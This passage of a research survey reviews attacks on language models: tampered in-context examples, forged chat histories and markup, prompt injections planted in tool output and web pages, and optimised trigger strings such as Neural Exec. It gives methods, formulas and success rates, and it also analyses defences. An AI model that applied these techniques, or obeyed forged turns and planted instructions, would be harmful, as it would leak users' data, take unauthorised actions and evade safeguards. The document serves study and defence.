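| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean examples before | Clean examples after | Onion |
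|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 94% | 2% | 56% | 34% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 19% | 70% | 18% | 67% |
| LLaMA-13B | 88% | 13% | 68% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 8% | 42% | 44% | 8% |

Putting the clean examples first helped every model, though none recovered fully. Against jailbreaks, clean examples worked better when placed last, just before the user's request. With four altered examples, GGI's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 62% without a defence, 66% with clean examples first and 9% with them last. On Vicuna-7B, it was 86% with clean examples first and 4% with them last.

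Zhou and colleagues explain the attack and the defence through attention. In a map of LLaMA-7B's attention weights for one sentiment prompt, the added tokens received more weight than anything else. The model also attended mostly to the earliest examples, so clean examples would have the most influence at the start. That fits most of the sentiment results but not the jailbreak results, where clean examples worked best at the end. The evidence is much weaker than Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiments on GCG suffixes, because Zhou and colleagues only observed attention.

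*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a different explanation. It proves that processing harmful examples in a prompt is functionally equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them, and argues that a safe example can therefore push the model back toward safe behavior.

A developer who knows which examples are clean could use only those. Adding clean examples as a defence makes sense only when an application has a small trusted set and also needs a larger, untrusted one. An attacker who expects this defence can include some clean examples in the prompt while computing the adversarial tokens. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the defence against such an attack.

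### Dividing a limited budget

GGI edits all the examples together. In *BAM-ICL*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who receives the examples one at a time and must alter each before seeing the next one or the final question. The total size of the edits is also limited. Some positions in the sequence may influence the answer more than others, so dividing this total equally among the examples, though simple, may not be the most effective choice.

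Their method therefore learns a budget in advance, using sample data from the same task. It takes a full set of examples and adjusts all of their embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, to make the right answer as unlikely as possible within the total limit. It then measures how far each example moved. If eᵢ is the original embedding of example i and δᵢ is the change to it, that example's share of the budget is

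γᵢ = (‖δᵢ‖ / ‖eᵢ‖) / Σⱼ (‖δⱼ‖ / ‖eⱼ‖)

If three examples move by 30%, 15% and 5% of their original length, their shares of the 50% total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attacker with a total budget of 2 would allocate 1.2 to the first example, 0.6 to the second and 0.2 to the third, instead of 0.67 to each. The method averages the shares over several runs.

In the actual attack, each new example gets its share. The method adjusts the embedding within that limit, finds real words close to the result and picks the one that raises the loss most. It replaces up to three tokens per example. These are the success rates with 12 examples:

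| Model and task | All examples edited together | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, film reviews | 75% | 42% | 53% |
| OPT-30B, film reviews | 62% | 32% | 42% |
| OPT-1.3B, news topics | 43% | 23% | 31% |
| OPT-30B, news topics | 37% | 19% | 25% |

Learning the budget adds between 6 and 11 points, but having to edit the examples one by one costs more than that. GGI also had a higher success rate than BAM-ICL in a direct comparison on news topics. (A separate table in the paper gives BAM-ICL success rates of up to 99% on film reviews, which are hard to reconcile with these.)

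BAM-ICL's main advantage over GGI is that its edits are harder to filter out. It replaces words instead of adding stray ones, and the perplexity of its examples stays near that of the originals. A filter applied to individual examples lowered its success rate by 20 points, compared with 40 for GGI, and adding clean examples at the front also lowered it less. But BAM-ICL started from a lower success rate, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily leave it with more successful attacks. Shuffling the examples can also weaken BAM-ICL, because its budget depends on their order.

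In jailbreak tests on Llama 3.1, BAM-ICL succeeded on fewer requests than GGI with four examples (17% compared with 24%) but on more with twelve (44% compared with 32%). Zhou and colleagues had reported 62% for GGI with four examples, so GGI's success evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

Chu and colleagues claim that BAM-ICL's edits preserve meaning, but in their published examples the edits often reverse it. A scathing film review becomes a rave but keeps the label "negative", and a kind message becomes a threatening one that is still labelled "not offensive". Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close. The model is then learning from wrongly labelled examples, which could mislead it without any subtle manipulation. A person checking the labels would catch this, but a perplexity filter wouldn't.

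### Who could edit the examples

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a model and also controls its hidden examples. Such an attacker is unlikely, because someone with that much control could retrain the model to misbehave or add a plain instruction to the prompt. The attack in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) also requires a lot of control, because one version changes the wording around the user's question as well as the examples.

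A more plausible attacker is an outsider who contributes to a pool of examples. A company might store labelled customer reviews and have its software retrieve a few as examples whenever it classifies a new one. The customer writes the review and the company assigns the label, which suits an attack that changes only the text. But the customer wouldn't know the model, the prompt format or which other examples would appear with the review.

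He and colleagues designed an attack for roughly this situation. They compute the edits on an open model that stands in for the unknown one. With no known question or target label, they try to disturb the stand-in's activations as much as possible:

maximise over edits: min over layers of ‖ h / ‖h‖ − h′ / ‖h′‖ ‖

Here h and h′ are a layer's activations at the end of the prompt, before and after the edit. Taking the minimum means an edit scores well only if it disturbs every layer. The edits can be synonyms, changed characters or a short suffix. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 10%, a much weaker effect than the control GGI achieved with gradients from the target model.

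BAM-ICL is less clearly suited to an outsider. Chu and colleagues say their attacker has black-box access, but both stages compute gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of the target or of a similar model. Using a similar model seems feasible, since edits computed on OPT-1.3B with four examples lost only 6 to 10 points when used on Llama 2.

An outsider would also rarely control every example in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues altered all of them in their attack, but the prompts in their defence test mixed clean and altered examples, much like prompts drawn from a partly poisoned pool. In that test, the models recovered much of their accuracy when the clean examples came first.

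Users don't normally see the examples in a system prompt, so they would be unlikely to notice edits to them, but the developer could. In the published illustrations, GGI leaves one to three odd words in each example. Zhou and colleagues argue that these are less conspicuous than typing errors, but they support this with perplexity scores for whole prompts, on which a few strange words have little effect, and report no test with human readers. The added words aren't always hard to find, since Onion removed enough of them to restore most of Vicuna's accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked people to judge prompts altered by their character and word edits, and the annotators found about 90% of them coherent, grammatical and fluent. A spelling checker might still flag a swapped letter that a person would miss.

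### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, released before 2025. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models with a milder kind of tampering. They put 32 labelled film reviews in the prompt, inserted a negation into some, and updated the labels so that every example remained correct. The models then classified ordinary reviews.

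| Model | Unaltered examples | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 95% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4, 2B version | 99.8% | 99% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

Even the vulnerable models performed well when half of the examples were altered. Llama-2-7B scored 86% when all the reviews were replaced with irrelevant facts, which was better than it did with the negations, so the negations were misleading the model and not merely failing to help it. When Qiu and colleagues altered 28 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B did worst with the altered ones nearest the question, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them first, so it is doubtful that one position for clean examples would suit every model.

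The larger models need the examples less. Gemma-4-31B classified every review correctly with no examples, and on a set of hard logic problems it scored 87% without examples and 86% with them. A model that can do the task without examples can ignore bad ones. Tampering should therefore matter most when the examples carry information the model can't get elsewhere, such as a company's own categories, and film reviews are a poor test of that case.

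Qiu and colleagues wrote their edits without optimising them against any model, so the results don't show how Gemma-4-31B would respond to optimised tokens. Chu and colleagues sent edits computed on an OPT model to DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger, and describe the success rate as similar. This is a reason not to assume that size alone protects a model.

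## Writing a false conversation history into the prompt

Worked examples show a model how a task has been solved before. An attacker can also fake earlier replies from the model itself. This can work because the model's only record of what it has said is the text it receives with each new message.

### How part of a message passes for an earlier turn

Wei and colleagues divide chat markup into three kinds of separator and the tags that name each speaker. The separators go between a tag and its text, between speakers, and between rounds of conversation. Developers train each model on its own version of this markup, but the model learns to recognise a pattern and doesn't apply a strict rule, so other text that resembles the markup can have the same effect. If a user's message contains such text, the model may read the beginning as an old request, the middle as its own reply, and only the end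 as the current request.

Only users of a chat website need to fake the history inside a message, because API callers can write the history themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when callers can also write the start of the next reply, the model continues as if it had written that text itself.

For the website case, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which model is running, who developed it or what markup it uses, and that the provider may reject messages containing the real markup. In their automated tests, they simulated a website through the API by letting the attack change only the content of one user message.

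The attacker first has to find a format that the model accepts. Wei and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidate formats, combines parts of the successful ones and changes the results further. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, writes the first candidates and suggests the changes. The search needs only replies from the target model, not gradients or token probabilities, and finds usable formats within about a dozen rounds.

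### The response retrieval test

Wei and colleagues score a format by starting a genuine conversation, planting a different one in the user's next message and asking the model to repeat its last reply. Suppose the genuine reply was "Tulips need full sun" and the planted one was "The museum opens at ten on Sundays". If the model treats the planted conversation as genuine, it should repeat the museum sentence.

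Models often rephrase, so the test measures overlap:

S(answer, reply) = tokens of the reply that appear in the answer / tokens in the reply

If the model answers "The museum opens at ten", and each word counts as one token, the answer contains five of the planted reply's seven tokens. The planted reply therefore scores 71%, and the genuine one scores 0%. A test succeeds if the planted reply scores above 50% and the genuine one below 50%, so an answer that repeats both doesn't count. The response retrieval rate is the share of conversation pairs on which the format succeeds.

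| Model | Best format from the search | OpenAI's markup | Llama-2's markup | Vicuna's markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 88% | 65% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 95% | 73% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 99% | 83% | 1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 85% | 1% | 97% |
| InternLM-7B | 82% | 62% | 70% | 73% |

Markup from another developer often worked well, but it failed almost completely in two cases, so an attacker can't rely on just any plausible format. The rates are slightly inflated because Wei and colleagues first removed conversations that the model failed to retrieve even with its own markup.

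A planted history can influence a model's opinions as well as its memory. When Wei and colleagues used the API to add two earlier turns in which Vicuna agreed with stereotypes, Vicuna's average rate of agreement with similar statements rose from 7% to 69%. They then tested several models with such turns planted inside a user message. When they replaced the markup that made the text look like a conversation with blank spaces, the text still had a notable effect on Vicuna-13B but not on the other models.

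### False agreement as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues used two kinds of false history to get past refusals. In one, the assistant has already agreed to help. The other adds examples of the assistant answering forbidden requests, which is the control method from the previous section in a different format. They combined both kinds with existing jailbreaks, including one that replaces sensitive words in a request with neutral placeholders.

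| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2-9B | InternLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions | 1% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Command and false agreement | 1% | 0% | 66% | 2% | 83% |
| Command, false agreement and examples | 1% | 1% | 37% | 26% | 88% |
| Word replacement | 84% | 68% | 77% | 62% | 95% |
| Word replacement and false agreement | 96% | 93% | 85% | 75% | 98% |
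| Word replacement, false agreement and examples | 96% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 98% |

In the paper's headline results, the attack worked on 86% of requests to Llama-3, 97% of those to Llama-2 and 98% of those to GPT-3.5, but most of this success came from word replacement rather than false histories. On both Llama models, a false history combined with a simple command almost never succeeded. The headline figures for these two models seem to come from a separate comparison of formats, in which the attack combined word replacement with false agreement. If so, the 86% on Llama-3 is only two percentage points above the rate for word replacement alone. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose gradually as the attack replaced more of the sensitive words.

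These figures also count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4 judged the content instead, the rates were up to 15 points lower, and less than six points lower on average.

On some models, the false history has an effect of its own. Wei and colleagues compared it with a role-play prompt that contained the same dialogue but openly asked the model to continue it. The false history succeeded more often than the role-play on Vicuna-7B (73% against 53%) and ChatGLM2-6B (91% against 39%), but less often on InternLM-7B (73% against 82%).

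Wei and colleagues discuss defences more than they test them. The one defence they encountered was OpenAI's filter for reserved markup. It caused most of the failures when they attacked GPT-3.5 using OpenAI's own format, which succeeded only 61% of the time. Attacks using formats found by their search avoided the filter and succeeded 98% of the time on average.

### Guessing the markup and delaying the answer

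Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, take a different approach to unknown markup, assuming that most developers build on open models and keep the published format because changing it degrades performance. When they retrained Gemma-2-2B to use Llama-3's format, its score on a helpfulness test fell from 41.2 to 28.8. An attacker can therefore work through a list of public formats. Their probe mixes two formats in one message and asks the model to repeat its last reply. The model treats its own format as markup and repeats pieces of the other as text. With about ten queries, the probe identified which of two formats was correct roughly 90% of the time.

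They then built two kinds of false history. In one, the assistant has begun to comply and the user asks it to continue. In the other, the assistant has to complete a word-substitution task before answering. This delays the harmful part of the reply, and Meng and colleagues had found that a model was more likely to begin a harmful answer after a stretch of harmless text. Here are the success rates with one attempt per request:

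| Model | Continue an earlier answer | Delay the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |

The drop from 57% to 0% between two versions of Llama suggests that Meta had trained the newer one to resist false beginnings. With ten attempts, each using a reworded request, the attack's success rate reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o. Ten independent attempts with a 53% chance each would almost always include a success, so some requests to GPT-4o must have been consistently harder. Judging the responses with a newer version of the same safety classifier raised the single-attempt success rate for GPT-4o from 53% to 74%.

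Here too, the attacks relied on more than the false agreement. Both histories also contain a forged system prompt, promises from the assistant never to refuse, and a bad answer that the user criticises. Removing the forged system prompt cut the "continue" attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 57% to 1%.

Meng and colleagues tested five defences on Gemma-2-9B and measured how many successful attacks got past each one. A perplexity filter stopped none of them, because the attacks are written in ordinary language. OpenAI's moderation service also let through every "continue" attack, in which the last message only asks the assistant to improve its previous answer. A second language model that checked the input did best, but let through 65% of the "continue" attacks and 69% of the delayed ones.

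False histories therefore take much less computation to produce than GCG suffixes, and they are harder to catch with filters that look for unreadable text. But in all these jailbreaks, the attacker is the user, who also receives the answer. Meng and colleagues sent their attacks to GPT-4o through the API, so their results are weaker evidence about chat websites.

### False turns in someone else's request

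A false history is more dangerous when someone other than its writer relies on the answer. In *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, Chen and Yao (2024) give the example of a student who ends an essay with invented dialogue in which the assistant has already praised the essay and awarded it an A+. An automated grader that accepts the dialogue as history may repeat the grade without assessing the essay. In another example, a user asks for a translation of a sentence about sunny weather and gets a sentence about rain. Someone who can't read the target language wouldn't notice the error.

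Chen and Yao tested the attack on the live ChatGPT and Qwen websites, using 200 harmless requests per platform and repeating each test five times. After the original request, they added a false reply and a new request, which usually asked the model to output a particular sentence.

| Text added to the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the request | 78.7% | 77.5% | 69.3% |
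| False reply that fits the request | 92.0% | 90.6% | 84.5% |
| Generic false refusal | 89.3% | 88.0% | 78.2% |
| Generic false refusal, without special markup | 85.3% | 83.8% | 76.5% |

The false conversation raised the attack's success rate by up to 15 points, but an ordinary command already worked most of the time. In some of the failed attacks, the model partly kept to the original task. In one reply, it printed the attacker's claim that all numbers are relative, then added that 5 + 7 is definitely 12.

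The translation example doesn't explain how an attacker would get text into the user's request. In the grading example, the student does this by writing the essay. An agent that reads web pages or email also takes in text that an attacker could have written. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, planted false turns in the data that tools return to an agent. They used two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which the attacker tries to make the agent take an unauthorised action, such as sending money or private data. Adding chat markup to a plain injected instruction raised the average success rate from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent.

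They also planted a seven-turn conversation that gradually makes the attacker's request seem reasonable. On average across the two collections, the attack succeeded 14% of the time when the conversation was written as plain text and 46% when it used the model's own markup.

Injections that used the wrong markup often failed. On InjecAgent, the open model GLM-4.5 followed 57% of the injected instructions written in its own format and at most 0.3% of those written in any other format tested. Keeping the format secret did not always protect closed models. Markup from the open model gpt-oss raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%, perhaps because OpenAI developed both models. But on the same tasks, no format raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than about two percentage points.

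One defence is to remove known markup from tool output. Chang and colleagues evaded filters that look for exact matches by randomly changing 10% of the characters in the markup, and the altered versions still worked better than plain injections on all three models tested. Commercial detectors lowered the attacks' success rate, but they discard the entire tool output when they find something suspicious, so the agent often can't finish the user's task.

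### Referring to a genuine history

An attacker may be able to exploit a real conversation history instead of inventing one. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can read but not change a user's earlier conversation with an agent. The attacker later plants one message in a web page, email or tool result, using a real detail from the conversation to justify an unauthorised action. For example, if a transfer failed earlier, the message might present a payment to the attacker as the way to complete it.

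Han and colleagues had a language model write short conversations based on customer-service dialogues with unresolved tasks. They didn't give the model the attacker's goal, so the conversations weren't designed to help the attack. The attacking program then picked a useful detail, such as a deadline, preference or failed task, and wrote a message that made the action the attacker wanted sound important, urgent or both.

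With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the attack succeeded in 33.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 20.3% for the collection's standard injection and 32.3% for ChatInject. (The 67.4% in the paper's abstract matches a different result, the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's own task.) On InjecAgent, the rates were 87.3%, 40.8% and 85.8%, in the same order. Referring to a real history therefore worked about as well as forging one, and it required no false markup that a filter could find.

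However, a separate test on AgentDojo suggests that the real details contributed less than the wording:

| Success rate | Without a real detail | With a real detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten to sound important or urgent | 38.0% | 44.6% |

The real detail added 5 to 7 points, and the rewriting added 13 to 15. With Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, the rewritten attack did slightly better without the detail (18.9%) than with it (16.5%). Han and colleagues don't report how many cases these figures cover, so small differences may be due to chance. Another detector cut the full attack's success rate to 6.2%.

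The attacker also needs access to a private conversation, for example through a malicious plugin. With that access, they may already be able to steal what they want, although reading a conversation isn't enough to move money. Better detection of false turns wouldn't stop this attack, because the history is true. Han and colleagues recommend checking each action against what the user has authorised, since a record of a failed transfer isn't permission to change the recipient.

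### What role training has changed

Developers now train models to rank instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (2026) ranks system instructions highest, followed by developer, user, and tool instructions. Instructions from each role can narrow the set of acceptable replies, but they can't allow a reply that a higher role has ruled out. During training, another model writes lower-priority instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones, and a program checks which instructions the model being trained follows.

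*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds training cases in which the system message says to process the user's message as text and the user's message contains a different task. This resembles the grading example, where the model should assess the essay without following instructions in it. The training made two models follow the hierarchy better, with little change in their scores on ordinary tasks. But *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found uneven results among leading models, both when users contradicted the system prompt and when tool output contradicted the user.

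Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how much the role itself matters in 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They gave the models conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a name, and varied only how the instructions were delivered. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed later instructions over an operator's instruction at the start of the system message. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, followed the operator's instruction in most conflicts. But when the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often, by 6 to 49 points, when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a user message with a text label.

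Their results also suggest why a forged boundary between turns could help an attacker. The first of two conflicting instructions took precedence 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. An attacker whose text comes last would therefore benefit if the model treated one message as two. This remains a guess, because Laddha and colleagues tested only real boundaries.

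Ranking roles also helps only if the model recognises who is speaking. Ye and colleagues tested this by forging the model's private reasoning instead of its earlier replies. They added reasoning in the model's own style to 313 harmful requests, using no gradients and one attempt per request. Compliance rose from at most 4% to between 17% and 52% in the GPT-5 family, and to more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. Keeping the argument but removing the model's style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

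They found the same confusion in agents. In four open models, text written like a user's message registered internally as 76% to 88% user text even when the markup labeled it as tool output. They then hid the same command in different web pages, telling the agent to upload a private file, and varied only the words around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

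## Optimised strings planted in documents and web pages

An attacker who plants a command in a web page can write the surrounding words by hand or compute them in much the same way that GCG computes a suffix. Computing them combines the two kinds of attack in this report, because an optimiser produces the string and a third party places it in material that somebody else's assistant will read.

The attacker then no longer knows the whole prompt, and a lot of other text may come between the string and the reply.

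### One string for many contexts

To allow for unknown surroundings, the attacker collects n sample contexts, such as different requests and different pages, and looks for a single string x that does well on average:

minimise over x: (1/n) · Σᵢ −log p(targetᵢ | beforeᵢ + x + afterᵢ)

If the attacker knows the exact prompt, the string only has to work in one context (n = 1). With more contexts, the search resembles the one for Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes, but the same formatting always followed those suffixes, while here the text after the string also varies. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes act mainly through the formatting tokens that open the reply, so it isn't clear that a string would still work with half a web page between it and those tokens.

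Suppose an attacker has three sample contexts and two candidate strings, which give the target these (invented) probabilities:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 2.37 | 60% |
| String B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

An attacker who optimised for context 1 alone would choose A, which almost never works in context 3. Averaging the losses favours B, because the logarithm heavily penalises a probability near zero. But if the three contexts were equally common, A would hijack more victims, so minimising the average loss doesn't always maximise successes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as a sum of probabilities, but its search minimises the average loss.

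### Neural Exec

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) divides an injection into a payload, which is the attacker's instruction in ordinary language, and a trigger, which gets the model to carry it out. A familiar handwritten trigger tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. The paper's triggers are computed, and typically consist of a 15-token prefix and a five-token suffix with the payload in between. An attacker can put any payload inside an existing trigger without computing a new one.

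No fixed phrase can serve as the target for every payload. The target is therefore whatever the model would answer if it received the payload alone:

minimise over prefix and suffix: E[ −log p(answer to payload | prompt containing prefix + payload + suffix) ]

The average covers payloads, prompts and surrounding text. Pasquini and colleagues drew the payloads from about 50,000 everyday instructions and the prompts from about a million combinations of tasks and documents. They inserted each injection at a random point in an innocent-looking passage. They also gave the answer's early tokens more weight, multiplying the loss on token j of an L-token answer by (L − j)², so in a long answer a token halfway through counts about a quarter as much as the first.

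The test of whether the triggers were universal used 100 new combinations of prompt and payload on each of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5. The models carried out the payload 91% of the time on average. On every model, the computed trigger was at least twice as successful as the best of 12 handwritten ones. These figures include replies in which the model also did the user's original task, and a user would be more likely to notice the attack in those replies.

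A planted injection also has to reach the model. Applications that search large collections usually split documents into chunks and retrieve only those whose embeddings are closest to the user's question, so an injection can fail because the software splits it across chunks or never retrieves it. Pasquini and colleagues excluded line breaks from their triggers, since software often splits documents there, and favoured triggers that changed the embedding of the surrounding passage as little as possible. With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, about 80% of the injections reached the prompt whole. If reaching the prompt whole were independent of whether the model then obeyed, the overall success rate would be about 0.80 × 0.91 = 73%.

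Handwritten triggers survived this process less often, mainly because they contained line breaks. An attacker could remove the breaks without an optimiser, but the triggers might then work less well because the breaks help separate them from the preceding text.

The surrounding passage still has to match what the user asks about. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) computes a separate string solely to get the injection retrieved. The method got planted text into the top results among millions of relevant documents with as few as ten tokens and without access to the model's weights.

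Pasquini and colleagues also used the computed triggers to design better handwritten ones. Like Geiping and colleagues' strings, the computed triggers contained many closing brackets and other fragments of code, and some imitated the model's own instruction tags. One handwritten trigger that combined these features, adapted to the two Mistral models, worked about as well as the computed triggers. A more general one was about five times as successful as earlier handwritten triggers against the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. An optimiser can therefore help an attacker even against a model on which the computed strings would fail.

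### Directing a web agent

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, attacked a web-browsing agent that used Llama-3.1-8B. The agent's software, Browser Gym, gives the model a simplified text version of each page and turns the model's reply into clicks and typing. To succeed, the planted string had to make the model output a particular command in a form that the software would accept.

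The researchers used copies of five real websites and chose a different action for the agent to take on each: clicking an advertisement, opening a blog, following a link to a Twitter page, closing the tab, and refusing to help the user cheat at chess. Some of these actions would suit the website's owner better than an outside attacker. For each site, the researchers optimised one string over 25 user instructions and tested it on 200. The agent took the chosen action at least 83% of the time on every site.

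That test varied the instruction on a single page, so a second test varied the page. Johnson and colleagues optimised a string on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to someone else, then tried it on 11 others. The agent leaked both the username and the password on seven of the eight original pages. It leaked at least one of them on six of the new pages, including both on three. An unfamiliar page therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar instruction, though eight pages is a small sample to optimise on.

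The login scenario is also less realistic than it sounds, because it requires a malicious browser extension to insert the string into the page, and an extension with that much control could probably read the password without the agent's help. An outsider could more plausibly put a string in a comment or an advertisement on somebody else's site.

Many of the failures had one of two causes. Some instructions pointed to a single obvious action, such as clicking a named link, and the agent took it. In other cases, the model began by reasoning about the task, as Browser Gym's prompt encouraged it to do, and never output the planted command. A string that controls the first words of a reply may therefore work poorly against agents that reason before they act.

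Computing a string took several hours with standard settings. Starting from a string that already contained the target command cut this to less than an hour, and sometimes less than ten minutes. This resembles the copying trick that GPT-5.5 found in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, and it raises the same question of how much the computed tokens add to a plain request. Johnson and colleagues can't answer it from their success rates because they didn't test a plain planted instruction.

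### Strings tested on commercial systems

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised strings on open models in *Imprompter* and tried them on two commercial chatbots, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. The strings were meant to make the chatbot collect personal details from the conversation and put them in the web address of an invisible image. When the user's browser loaded the image, it would send the details to the attacker's server.

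This target is different for every conversation, because the details are different. Fu and colleagues averaged the loss over sample conversations and added a second term for the part of the address that never changes:

loss = average loss on the whole target + λ · average loss on its fixed opening

The extra weight λ matters because a small error there can stop the image from loading, however good the rest of the output is.

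They compared the computed strings with a plain-language request for the same thing, using 25 conversations containing personal details. The last column is the product of the other two and estimates how much leaked overall.

| Chatbot and prompt | Valid image address | Share of details included, when valid | Estimated share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, plain request | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| LeChat, computed string | 100% | 41% | 41% |
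| ChatGLM, plain request | 40% | 48% | 19% |
| ChatGLM, computed string | 92% | 63% | 58% |

The computed strings made the chatbots produce a valid address much more reliably, but they weren't consistently better at finding the details. Another computed string produced valid addresses on ChatGLM 96% of the time but leaked nothing useful.

Fu and colleagues could do this without access to the commercial models' weights because both companies had released similar open models. They note that the attack may not transfer to a chatbot with no similar open model. Their strings also had an easier position in the prompt than Pasquini and colleagues' triggers, because in the main scenario they come last, like a suffix. The victim finds the string on a prompt-sharing website and pastes it into the chat. Fu and colleagues also suggest planting such strings in web pages and emails, but they tested them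 as user messages.

Mistral rated the problem as medium severity and stopped its chatbot from displaying external images four days after Fu and colleagues reported it. This blocked the leak but did not make the model better at recognising the string. The ChatGLM team responded only after several attempts to reach them, and had begun working on the problem when the paper came out.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to optimise strings directly on Google's closed Gemini models. Google let developers train customised versions of these models and reported the training loss. The researchers requested training steps so small that the model effectively stayed the same. The loss therefore gave a noisy measure of how likely the original model was to produce their target output.

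They took 40 handwritten injections from a public collection and put 20 computed tokens before each one and 20 after it. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. They counted a reply as a success only if it followed the injection without mentioning it to the user, a stricter standard than the collection's own.

| Model | Handwritten injection alone | With tokens from the random search | With tokens guided by the loss |
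|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using strings from 1.5 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

On the first two models, the loss accounted for only a little over half of the improvement. The rest came from trying many random strings and keeping the one that worked best. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, strings from the random search did almost as well as optimised ones. The success rates in the first two rows are probably somewhat too high for both searches, because Labunets and colleagues used the same trials to choose the best version of each string and to calculate its success rate.

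Labunets and colleagues optimised each string for one known prompt, without averaging over several contexts. Google had earlier attacked Gemini 1.5 Flash itself with up to 15 million queries, looking for universal strings that would make it disclose sensitive information, and succeeded at most 9% of the time. The goals and methods differed, but the gap in success rates is a reason not to assume that Labunets and colleagues' strings would work in unfamiliar contexts.

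Google offered the training for free and all the attacks together cost less than $10, so time was a bigger obstacle than money. A single string took about 15 hours to optimise for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In April 2025, Google ruled out very small training steps and required at least four examples per batch, so that developers could no longer match a loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits also make the service less useful to honest developers.

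RSAC's more recent *Rotten Apples* tested a Neural Exec trigger on the small language model that Apple builds into its phones and computers. It describes an app that uses this model to process emails or web pages, some of which an attacker controls. The researchers placed the trigger around an instruction to produce offensive text, surrounded both with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and disguised the offensive words to get them past Apple's input and output filters. The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 randomly assembled prompts.

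RSAC believes users and apps can't read the Apple model's weights, but its article doesn't explain how the researchers obtained a trigger that worked on it. The article also gives no success rate for a handwritten trigger, so the 76% doesn't show how much the optimisation helped. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that attackers could have reached health data or family videos through vulnerable apps, but the test only made the model write offensive text. RSAC estimates from the number of reviews in Apple's app store that roughly 100,000 to a million people used such apps. It reported the attack in October 2025 and found no sign that anyone had used it. Apple added protections in March 2026.

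### What the attacker still needs

Knowledge of the model is the hardest requirement to avoid. Johnson and colleagues' strings failed on the two other models they tried, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even though these were also small and open. Hofer and colleagues computed strings on open models with four billion parameters, but these didn't transfer to GPT-5. An attacker without leaked loss values or an open model closely related to the target can use only methods that need just the target's replies.

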